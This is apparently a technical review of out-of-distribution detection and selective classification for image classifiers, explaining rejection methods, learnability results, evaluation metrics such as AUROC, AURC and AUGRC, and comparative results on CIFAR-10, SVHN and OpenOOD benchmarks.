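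They compared the two procedures on ImageNet with four epistemic scores. On an OOD set of plant photographs, reject-or-classify failed to reject 51.8% of the images when it used the largest class score, and the new method lowered this by 3.5 percentage points. With a score based on the nearest held-out images, reject-or-classify failed to reject 58.5%, and the new method lowered this by 7.4 points. The error rate rose slightly elsewhere, by 0.2 points on ordinary ImageNet images with the first score and by 1.0 point on corrupted images with the second. About half of the plant photographs still got a label under the new method, so it improves the use of a score but cannot compensate for a weak one.

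The method learns the "reject" probability from ID images with extreme scores, and the operator chooses their 5% share. That share doesn't measure how many OOD images will arrive, so the "reject" probability is also different from the $q$ in the cost example.

### What ID images alone cannot determine

All these practical rules can run without OOD images, but none can guarantee a near-optimal result for every kind of unfamiliar image. A problem is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, will very probably find a solution close to the best one, whatever the source of the data. Franc and colleagues proved that the combined problem of rejecting both ID mistakes and OOD images is not PAC learnable from ID images alone whenever the algorithm has at least two different rejection rules to choose from.

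Suppose a system must accept at least 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and the unfamiliar images will be either all wolves or all buses. The 5% it can reject should be the photographs that look most like wolves (mostly dogs) in the first case and most like buses (mostly trucks and automobiles) in the second. But the training photographs are the same in both cases, so the algorithm must return the same rule or choose one at random, even with a million more CIFAR-10 photographs.

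The theorem concerns detection across every possible pair of ID and OOD sources, so detection may still work when the possible pairs are restricted. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies which assumptions make OOD detection learnable, leaving class errors aside. Assuming that ID and OOD images never coincide is not enough, because they may still lie arbitrarily close together.

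Detection becomes possible if every OOD image lies more than some known distance from every ID image. A safe algorithm can then accept only the images that lie within that distance of a training image. It never accepts an OOD image, and it accepts a growing share of ID images as the training set grows. If the ID images also occupy a region of limited size, one can calculate in advance how many training images are enough. Otherwise the number depends on the particular ID source. Garov and Chaudhuri found similar results when ID and OOD images do not overlap and the density of either kind changes smoothly.

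The distance-based methods for single networks make much the same assumption, but in feature space. The assumption is plausible for house numbers but much less so for wolves. It also fails if the network's features collapse.

### What an unlabelled sample adds

Operators can replace some of these assumptions with data. A system in use receives a mixture of ID and OOD images, and recording them needs no labelling. Franc and colleagues use such a sample in a method called POSCOD:

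1. Train the classifier on labelled ID images as usual, and estimate the expected loss $r(x)$ from its softmax probabilities.
2. Combine the ID images with the unlabelled ones, and train a second classifier to tell which of the two sets an image came from.
3. Convert the second classifier's output into an estimate of $g(x)$.
4. Add the two terms with the weights given earlier, and set the threshold on ID images to accept the required share.

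Suppose both sets contain 10,000 images and 10% of the unlabelled ones are OOD. An ordinary truck photograph is nearly as common in the unlabelled set as in the ID set, so the odds that it came from the unlabelled set are 0.9. In general, the odds are $0.9 + 0.1\,g(x)$, which gives

$$g(x) = 10 \times \text{odds} - 9$$

If the second classifier gives a house number odds of 4, its density ratio is 31. The ordinary truck has a ratio of 0.

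The operator does not have to know the 10% OOD share. Even the most typical ID photograph could have come from the unlabelled set, and in this example the probability that it came from the ID set is at most $1/1.9$, or 0.53. POSCOD fits this maximum along with the rest of the second classifier and calculates the OOD share from it. An ordinary binary classifier allows probabilities up to 1, which would be right only if every unlabelled image were OOD.

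Estimating the OOD share requires an OOD source that contains no ordinary ID images, since the data could not distinguish them from the ID images already in the mixture. The second classifier's formula must also fit the features reasonably well. If a new camera makes all the unlabelled photographs blurrier than the training set, blurred trucks may look like OOD images, because unlabelled data cannot separate the effect of the blur from the presence of OOD images.

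On ImageNet, POSCOD's averaged cost ranged from 4.2% to 7.4% across five OOD sets when half of its unlabelled sample was OOD, compared with 9.4% to 17.5% for softmax confidence. These conditions favoured POSCOD because the OOD images in its unlabelled sample came from the same collections as the test images, while softmax confidence used no OOD images.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested how a similar two-part method performs when the unlabelled sample contains the wrong kind of OOD image. They trained it with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and tested it on SVHN. With random internet images in the unlabelled sample, its average cost was 0.289, not much better than the 0.318 for softmax confidence. When SVHN images made up 10% of the sample, the cost fell to 0.221. But an additive rule with a feature score computed only from ID images did better in both tests, with costs of 0.204 and 0.198.

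## Measuring how well rejection works

A test of a rejection system can measure how well the uncertainty score separates ID from OOD images, or how many of the labels that remain after rejection are correct. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that most research on OOD detection aims to catch a classifier's mistakes but measures only how well a score separates ID from OOD images.

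Each test image can have an outlier label, which records whether it comes from another source, and a failure label, which records whether the classifier's prediction is wrong.

| Image | Outlier label | Failure label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph, labelled correctly | ID | Correct |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, labelled wrongly | ID | Failure |
| Blurred truck, labelled "truck" | Debatable | Correct |
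| House number, given any label | OOD | Failure |

Under covariate shift, the outlier label is subjective because nobody can say exactly how much blur makes a photograph out-of-distribution (OOD). The failure label is still clear because we can check whether the classifier was wrong, for example whether it called a blurred truck something else.

### Separating ID from OOD images

AUROC, the ranking probability used in earlier sections, is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of OOD images that the system flags against the share of ID images that it flags, for every possible threshold. Suppose three ID photographs have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD house numbers have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The house number has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one photograph and one house number, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

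AUROC covers every threshold, so it can be high even when a detector does poorly at the one threshold a system uses. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports an AUROC of 89.9% for ODIN, a detector based on an adjusted softmax confidence, at telling CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers in SVHN. ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers at a threshold that flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. A threshold chosen using CIFAR-100 images reduced the misses to 17% but flagged 20% of the CIFAR-10 images.

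They also object to choosing a new threshold for each OOD test set, since a system in use has to apply one threshold to every image it receives. They recommend setting the threshold on ID images or a separate OOD set and using it for every test.

Their own measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), rewards a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, so that a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. It averages the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images missed over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This works out to a simple formula:

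$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 + \text{mean ID score} - \text{mean OOD score}\big)$$

A lower AUTC is better, and a useless detector gets 0.5. If the mean scores are 0.02 for familiar images and 0.30 for unfamiliar ones, the AUTC is 0.36. Dividing every score by ten raises it to 0.486, although the ranking of the images is unchanged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to the scale of the scores. This sensitivity makes it a poor way to compare ensembles with single networks, whose scores often differ in scale.

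### Two meanings of "positive"

Another common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive, which varies between papers. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts ID images as positive, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) counts OOD images as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID images that the system flags when it catches 95% of OOD images.

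FPR95 can differ greatly between the two conventions for the same detector. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.91 under both conventions, but FPR95 is 25% if ID images are positive and 61% if OOD images are. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) instead uses the share of OOD images that the detector catches when it flags 5% of ID images. In this example, that share is 75%.

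The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) also depends on which group is treated as positive. If OOD images are positive, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the system flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. An uninformative score has an AUPR equal to the share of positive images in the test set. For the combined CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, that share is 0.72 if OOD images are positive and 0.28 if ID images are, as in the tests by Turkoglu and colleagues. An AUPR of 0.75 could therefore be a strong result or barely better than chance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers do not state which group they treat as positive.

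### How the share of OOD images changes the result

Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD images in the stream, $t$ the share of OOD images that the detector flags and $f$ the share of ID images that it flags. The share of flagged images that are OOD is then

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The table is for a detector that flags 95% of OOD images and 5% of ID images. It compares the detector's results on a stream of 10,000 images, 1% of them OOD, with its results on the two test sets combined.

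| | Stream with 1% OOD | CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images flagged | 95 of 100 | 24,730 of 26,032 |
| ID images flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 500 of 10,000 |
| All flagged images | 590 | 25,230 |
| Share of flagged images that are OOD | 16% | 98% |
| Share of accepted images that are OOD | 0.05% | 12% |

The ROC curve is the same in both cases. However, about five of every six images sent to a reviewer in the stream are ordinary photographs, while in the combined test sets almost all are house numbers. The accepted images also include far more house numbers in the combined test sets than in the stream.

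*What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too favourable when OOD inputs are rare, and considers AUPR better suited to such cases. In the 1% stream, a detector that catches 95% of the OOD images can flag only about 1% of the ID images if half of the images it flags are to be OOD. Reducing the share of ID images flagged from 5% to 1% barely changes AUROC but cuts the reviewers' work from 590 images to about 190.

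In many standard test mixtures, more than half of the images are OOD. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, call this unrealistic and therefore prefer to report measures that do not depend on the proportion of OOD images. An AUPR from such a mixture is a poor guide to the performance of a system that rarely receives unfamiliar images.

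### Accuracy on the accepted images

To test whether rejection leaves the remaining labels correct, researchers use selective risk, the average loss on the images that the classifier labels itself:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{total loss on accepted images}}{\text{number of accepted images}}$$

If each wrong label counts as 1 and each correct one as 0, selective risk is the error rate on accepted images. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that other losses can be more suitable, for example when some classes are much rarer than others. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. With a good score, the risk falls as the system rejects more images.

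An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information as a risk-coverage curve by plotting accuracy on the remaining images against the share rejected. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 1 minus the AURC.

Two curves can cross, so that one score is better when the system rejects few images and the other is better when it rejects many. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) gives such an example and uses the area to choose between the scores. But the area gives equal weight to every rejection rate, including rates that no operator would choose. If reviewers can handle at most 10% of the images, the part of the curve beyond 10% is irrelevant.

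*CUSP* (2026) adds that the area is an offline measure and does not show that a rejection policy would work in live use. The researcher sorts the whole test set by uncertainty and removes the most uncertain images first, whereas a live system has to decide on each image as it arrives, using a threshold set in advance.

### Flaws in the area under the risk-coverage curve

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for all research on detecting a classifier's failures. Two years later, several of the same researchers argued against it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). Their main objection is that a few confident mistakes can dominate the result.

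Suppose a system labels ten images, one of them wrongly, and ranks them from most to least confident. If the mistake comes first, the error rate is 1 when the system accepts one image, 1/2 when it accepts two, and so on down to 1/10 when it accepts all ten. The average of these ten values is 0.293. If the mistake comes second, the first value drops to 0 and the average falls to 0.193.

| Position of the mistake | AURC | AUGRC |
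|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 6th | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 10th (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the mistake from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.100, but moving it from fifth to sixth lowers it by only 0.020. Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all images instead of the number of accepted images. Each move down one place then lowers the measure by 0.010.

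AUGRC is the share of all incoming images that are undetected mistakes, averaged over all levels of coverage. On a large test set it depends on only two quantities, the classifier's accuracy $a$ and the failure-AUROC $F$, which is the probability that a wrongly labelled image gets a higher uncertainty score than a correctly labelled one:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - F)\,a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

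With an accuracy of 95% and a failure-AUROC of 0.9, AUGRC is 0.006. Raising either quantity while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC, but doesn't always lower AURC. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC was better for a score based on Monte Carlo dropout than for a competing method with both higher accuracy and a better ranking. This happened because of a few confident mistakes on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

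Failure-AUROC alone is also misleading when the classifiers differ. Jaeger and colleagues explain that each classifier makes different mistakes, so each is scored on a different test. A method that lowers accuracy by adding easily detected mistakes can get a higher failure-AUROC and still leave more wrong labels undetected.

Other corrections compare AURC with the best possible ordering. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the best ordering gives 100% accuracy up to a coverage of $a$ and an accuracy of $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* explains that excess AURC is the area between this limit and the actual curve. Excess AURC was meant to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy, but according to Traub and colleagues it does not remove it fully. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) rescales the excess so that perfect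 ordering scores 0 and random rejection scores 1. The rescaled score is easier to interpret but still gives heavy weight to confident mistakes. In the ten-image example, a mistake ranked as the most confident prediction scores 3.1, about three times the score for random rejection.

These summaries also usually treat all mistakes as equal. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even if one makes more serious mistakes, and that the system with the better AURC can have the lower utility. Basing the loss on how serious each mistake is in practice avoids the problem. Xia and Bouganis do this with a loss of $\beta$ for a wrong label on an ID image and $1 - \beta$ for an accepted OOD image. They found that the relative performance of methods changed with $\beta$ and with the share of OOD images, so a ranking from one application may not hold for another.

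### The rejection curve for CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested their single-network method, DUQ, with an accuracy-rejection curve that includes OOD images. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the procedure is:

1. Combine the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the 26,032 SVHN test images.
2. Compute a label and an uncertainty score for each image. Mark every label on an SVHN image as wrong, and check the CIFAR-10 labels as usual.
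3. Sort all 36,032 images by uncertainty and reject them one by one, starting with the most uncertain.
4. After each rejection, plot the accuracy on the images that remain.

A classifier that is 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 gets 9,500 of the 36,032 images right, so its curve starts at 26.4%. The theoretical maximum curve, which assumes a perfect classifier that rejects every house number before any photograph, starts at 10,000/36,032, or 27.8%. After the perfect classifier rejects half of the images, the remaining 18,016 include all 10,000 photographs, so its accuracy is 55.5%. Its accuracy reaches 100% once it has rejected all the house numbers, which make up 72.2% of the images.

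The table shows this maximum and three possible curves for the 95%-accurate classifier. "Perfect order" rejects all house numbers first, then the 500 mislabelled photographs. "House numbers only" also rejects all house numbers first, but then rejects photographs at random.

| Share rejected | Theoretical maximum | Perfect order | House numbers only | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.8% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
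| 50% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| 72.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 26.4% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 26.4% |

The low starting point comes mainly from the number of house-number images and is a poor measure of the classifier. A method's curve should therefore be compared with the theoretical maximum at the same rejection rate. The area under the curve is also limited to that of the theoretical maximum, which is only 0.633.

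The first 72.2% of the curve mostly measures how well the score finds house numbers. "Perfect order" and "house numbers only" are identical over this range and differ only in the last 28%, where the system has to find the mislabelled photographs. The curve also starts higher when the underlying classifier is more accurate, so a higher curve does not always mean a better uncertainty score.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider this test closer to real use than AUROC because it combines OOD detection with the detection of difficult ID images. The way it counts mistakes is closer to real use, but a stream in which 72% of the images are house numbers is unusual. If there were 10,000 photographs and 101 house numbers, about 1% of the total, the theoretical maximum accuracy would be 99% with no images rejected and 100% after rejecting 1% of them. The same classifier would start at 94.1%, and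 most of its mistakes would be on photographs.

Definitions of coverage also differ. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts every accepted OOD image as an error, as the DUQ test does, but measures coverage on ID images alone. By that definition, the detector that flags 95% of OOD images and 5% of ID images has a coverage of 95%, but its coverage is 30% if every image in the combined test sets is included. A risk-coverage curve is hard to interpret unless its source states which definition it uses.

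### When rejecting a familiar image is right

AUROC for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection treats all in-distribution (ID) images alike, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. If an ID photograph of a cat gets a higher uncertainty score than an OOD image of a house number, AUROC falls. This happens even if the classifier would have labeled the cat a dog, in which case rejecting the photograph prevents a mistake by the whole system.

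Suppose a score ranks the 5% of photographs that the classifier mislabels at the top, all the house numbers next, and the correctly labelled photographs at the bottom. A threshold just below the house numbers leaves only correct labels, so rejection is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.95 because the mislabelled photographs rank above the house numbers. Moving those photographs to the bottom, as the most familiar images, raises the AUROC to 1. But the system then accepts all of the classifier's mistakes, and rejecting more photographs raises the error rate among those it accepts. As described earlier, Xia and Bouganis found that some real detectors had improved at OOD detection partly in this way.

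The same problem can arise at a single threshold. The next table again uses the stream of 10,000 images with 1% OOD, assuming that the classifier mislabels 495 (5%) of the 9,900 photographs. Both detectors flag 95 house numbers and 495 photographs, so they are at the same point on the ROC curve.

| | Flags the 495 mislabelled photographs | Flags 495 photographs at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled photographs accepted | 0 | About 470 |
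| House numbers accepted | 5 | 5 |
| Error rate on the 9,410 accepted images | 0.05% | 5.05% |
| Flagged images that would have been errors | 590 of 590 | About 120 of 590 |

By the outlier label, 84% of the first detector's flags are false alarms. By the failure label, none are.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving out misclassified ID images when measuring how well a score handles new classes. The evaluation then compares OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so ranking mistakes as familiar no longer improves a score's result. It does not measure how well the score finds those mistakes, so a second figure is needed alongside it.

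Franc and colleagues instead set limits on the share of ID and OOD inputs a method accepts, then compare error rates on the accepted ID inputs. In an artificial example with three overlapping classes and 25% OOD inputs, they required each method to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. They could compute ideal scores because they knew the true distributions. The best possible score for separating ID from OOD inputs had an AUROC of 0.88 and an error rate of 15.7% on accepted ID inputs. Combining it with the probability of a wrong label kept the AUROC at 0.88 and lowered the error rate to 13.3%. The probability of a wrong label on its own had an AUROC of 0.76 and could not meet both limits.

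This measure covers both questions, but someone has to choose the limits. A method that narrowly misses a limit gets no error rate, so the ROC curve is still useful for finding limits that the methods can meet.

### What to report

A threshold tuned on the test images makes a system look better than it would be in use. Li and colleagues measured this effect with a CIFAR-100 classifier that used one threshold for unfamiliar images and another for likely mistakes. Their F1 score combines the share of accepted images that are labelled correctly with the share of all ID images that are accepted and labelled correctly. On a test with handwritten digits, the score was 26.0% when the thresholds were chosen using CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and 31.9% when they were chosen on the test images. Their main F1 measure uses the best thresholds on the test images, so it gives an upper limit on performance.

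A report on rejection should therefore state where the threshold came from and the results at that threshold. The table gives an example for the detector that flags photographs at random.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Test images and OOD share | 9,900 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from SVHN, 1% OOD |
| Source of the threshold | 95th percentile of scores on held-out CIFAR-10 images, fixed before the test |
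| Error rate with no rejection | 5% on ID images, 5.95% on all images |
| ID images rejected | 5% |
| OOD images accepted | 5% |
| Coverage of all images | 94.1% |
| Error rate on accepted ID images | 5% |
| Error rate on all accepted images, with OOD counted as errors | 5.05% |
| Images sent to review | 590, of which 16% are OOD |

The error rate on ID images is 5% both with and without rejection, so this detector does not help find the classifier's mistakes on those images. An AUROC for OOD detection would not show this. A report should also give AUROC and the full risk-coverage curve for each OOD set, since other operators may need a different threshold. If some mistakes are worse than others, it should state how much worse. *When should we trust the annotation?* also reports the coverage a system achieves at a target error rate, and checks on separate data that the error rate stays within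 the target.

With only 100 house numbers, the share of OOD images accepted is uncertain by about 2 percentage points in either direction (one standard error). It is better to measure this share on all 26,032 SVHN images and then calculate the result for a realistic mixture. If the system accepts a share $c$ of ID images with an error rate of $e$, and accepts a share $m$ of OOD images, the error rate on all accepted images is

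$$\frac{(1 - \pi)\,c\,e + \pi m}{(1 - \pi)\,c + \pi m}$$

For the detector in the table, this gives 5.05% when 1% of images are OOD, 5.6% when 10% are, and 16.4% for the combined CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets. If a report gives $c$, $e$ and $m$ separately, operators can repeat the calculation with the OOD share they expect.

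## Results for CIFAR-10 models on SVHN and other shifted images

Published scores for CIFAR-10 models depend on the network, the training recipe and the exact test images as well as on the uncertainty method. If one study reports an AUROC of 94% and another reports 97%, the difference is therefore little evidence about which method is better. Methods can be meaningfully compared only within a study that trained them in a similar way. This section covers the SVHN house numbers first, which are usually the easiest case, then photographs of new classes, and then corrupted photographs of known classes.

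### House numbers

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues reported that DUQ, which scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centre, matched or beat deep ensembles on difficult pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This pair was considered difficult because some detectors that model whole images failed on it. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists an AUROC of 14.3% for WAIC, a likelihood-based detector from 2018, which means that WAIC usually gave higher familiarity scores to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

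Mukhoti and colleagues later compared DUQ with other methods using the same architecture for each, Wide-ResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. They trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. The three right-hand columns give AUROC in percent.

| Method | Uncertainty score | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
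| Single network | Softmax entropy | 96.0 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Single network | Energy | 96.0 | 94.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| DUQ | Distance to nearest centre | 94.6 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | Predictive entropy | 96.0 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | Feature density | 96.0 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | Predictive entropy | 96.6 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble of five | Mutual information | 96.6 | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

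On SVHN, DDU and the ensemble scored above 97%, while the other methods scored between 93.7% and 94.6%. With softmax entropy, a random house number looked more familiar than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in 5.6% of pairs, compared with 2.1% for DDU. The 3.4-point gap between these two methods' scores is much larger than the margins Mukhoti and colleagues report, 0.4 for softmax entropy and 0.2 for DDU. The difference between DDU and the ensemble's entropy is within the margins, but DDU needs one network instead of five.

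DUQ did slightly worse than softmax entropy here, and SNGP's result, with a margin of 1.3 points, was too variable to separate from softmax entropy's. Mukhoti and colleagues used the settings from the original papers for both methods, so further tuning for this architecture might have helped. The experiment suggests that the advantage DUQ showed in 2020 does not carry over to every network, but it does not refute that result, which came from a different set-up.

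### Why total uncertainty did as well as mutual information

In theory, mutual information should suit OOD detection better than predictive entropy, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. On SVHN, mutual information did slightly worse, scoring 97.2% against 97.7% for entropy. Malinin and Gales had also found entropy better in earlier experiments.

Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the choice of test images. CIFAR-10 is curated and has few ambiguous photographs, so most ID images have low aleatoric uncertainty. High entropy is therefore a good sign that an image is unfamiliar, whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Entropy also flags a house number that every one of the five networks rates as 50% truck and 50% ship, whereas its mutual information is 0.

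Entropy would be misleading if many of the incoming images were blurry and could show either a cat or a dog. In the digit-labelling experiment described earlier, the ensemble's mutual information was among the best scores, while its predictive entropy did worse than DDU. CIFAR-10 is a poor test of whether a score can tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, because it contains too few ambiguous images for the difference to matter.

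### How much depends on the network

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other residual or densely connected architectures, again with 25 runs each. The table gives AUROC on SVHN in percent.

| Score | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-110 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
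| DDU | 97.9 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 97.7 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 97.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 95.8 |

DDU came first or tied with the ensemble on all four networks. It led softmax entropy by 3.4 points on the Wide-ResNet but only 1.0 on ResNet-50, where all the methods were within 1.7 points of each other. A researcher who tested only ResNet-50 might conclude that the choice of method hardly matters on SVHN. DUQ did worse than softmax entropy on two of the networks and better on the other two.

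Mukhoti and colleagues also tested DDU's density score on VGG-16, an older network without residual connections. On SVHN, feature density scored 89.3% without spectral normalization and 89.6% with it, while an ensemble of VGG-16 networks scored 92.8%. On the Wide-ResNet, normalization raised the density result from 96.1% to 97.9%. These results fit the argument about feature collapse, although VGG-16 differs from the Wide-ResNet in other ways and is about two points less accurate.

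The results changed more when they trained the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 and kept SVHN as the OOD set. Softmax entropy scored 77.4%, the ensemble's predictive entropy 79.5% and its mutual information 77.0%, so training five networks brought little or no benefit. SNGP scored 85.7% and DDU 87.5%. Softmax entropy scored 85.4% in the network with spectral normalization, so DDU's advantage did not come from the density score alone. The ensemble also scored lower on SVHN than on Tiny ImageNet (about 83%), even though house numbers look much less like the training images.

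### New classes in similar photographs

Like CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) show objects and animals. In the Wide-ResNet comparison, every method did worse on these two datasets than on SVHN. The best score on CIFAR-100 was 92.1%, for the ensemble's predictive entropy. It put 7.9% of pairs in the wrong order, nearly four times the share for DDU on SVHN.

The methods' scores were also closer together. CIFAR-100 scores ranged from 85.9% to 92.1%, but the lowest was 88.9% if DUQ is excluded. Replacing softmax entropy with feature density, or a single network with an ensemble of five, raised the score by two to three points. On Tiny ImageNet, mutual information did better than the ensemble's entropy, and DDU did slightly better than both. The best-scoring method therefore differed between the two near-OOD sets, even though the trained networks were the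 same.

Some of these mistakes would matter little to a user. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10's truck class excludes. Pickup trucks therefore count as unfamiliar in an AUROC test, and a low uncertainty score for one lowers the AUROC, though many users would accept the label "truck". A wolf labelled "dog" could be a more serious error, but the AUROC gives both images the same weight.

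### The OpenOOD benchmark

Many researchers now use a common test suite, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Its CIFAR-10 benchmark works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, for choosing the detector's settings.
3. Test the detector with the remaining 9,000 CIFAR-10 images as the ID set.
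4. Use CIFAR-100 and the rest of Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlaps with CIFAR.
5. Use SVHN, the handwritten digits of MNIST, pictures of textures and the scenes of Places365 as far-OOD sets, without 1,305 scene images that overlap in content.

The 20 classes in step 2 do not appear in the OOD test sets. Earlier researchers often chose settings using the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the OOD training images also appeared in the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

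According to the benchmark paper, no method wins on every dataset. The division into near and far sets is based on a judgement about content for CIFAR-10, but on how difficult each set was for detectors for ImageNet. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same CIFAR-10 groups, so the benchmark is still current.

*OODD* (2025) gives baseline results for the energy score with OpenOOD's ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The AUROC was 87.6% on near-OOD images and 91.2% on far-OOD images. Catching 95% of the near-OOD images meant also flagging 61% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 42% for far-OOD images. In the earlier stream of 10,000 images with 1% OOD, catching 95 near-OOD images would send about 6,070 ordinary photographs to reviewers. An AUROC near 88% can therefore be of little use when reviewers need to see nearly all unfamiliar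 images.

### A 2026 comparison of fourteen methods

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, running each method three times and using its epistemic score. Their near-OOD set was CIFAR-100. Their far-OOD result is an average over MNIST, SVHN, textures and Places365, so it doesn't show how the methods performed on SVHN alone.

| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
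|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 95.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 |
| DDU | 95.2 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.6 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.8 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| Evidential network | 90.3 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| Posterior network | 93.5 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, half of units dropped | 93.4 | 83.7 | 89.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, a tenth dropped | 94.9 | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| SNGP | 94.6 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
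| Natural posterior network | 94.7 | 25.6 | 21.9 |

The other four methods scored between 81.5% and 83.1% on near-OOD images and between 81.6% and 87.2% on far-OOD images. Deep ensembles and DDU had the two highest scores on both sets. Most differences were larger than the variation between runs, which had a median standard deviation of 0.2 points for near-OOD and 0.8 points for far-OOD detection.

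SNGP came twelfth of fourteen on CIFAR-100 images in this test, although it had clearly beaten softmax entropy on them in the Wide-ResNet experiment. The two tests used different architectures and different scores (Mukhoti and colleagues used SNGP's predictive entropy, and Paplhám and colleagues used its epistemic estimate), so it is unclear which difference was responsible. The natural posterior network, a variant of the posterior network, usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs, even though its accuracy was normal.

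The fourteen methods ranked in almost the same order on the near-OOD and far-OOD tests, with a rank correlation of 0.92. By that measure, the far-OOD sets as a group still separate good methods from poor ones for a ResNet-18 without pretraining.

### Good detectors that miss the classifier's own mistakes

Paplhám and colleagues also measured how well each score found wrong labels on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They used the human labels of CIFAR-10H and the rescaled area under the risk-coverage curve, where 0 is best and 1 is random. When each wrong label counted as 1, the ranking of methods correlated at only 0.40 with the ranking for near-OOD detection and 0.16 with that for far-OOD detection.

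In this test, the deep ensemble and the last-layer Laplace approximation did much better with total uncertainty than with its epistemic part alone. The ensemble scored 0.28 with total uncertainty and 0.62 with the epistemic part. The Laplace approximation scored 0.32 with total uncertainty and 0.98 with the epistemic part, which is close to rejecting images at random. DDU did slightly better with feature density (0.31) than with its softmax output (0.34).

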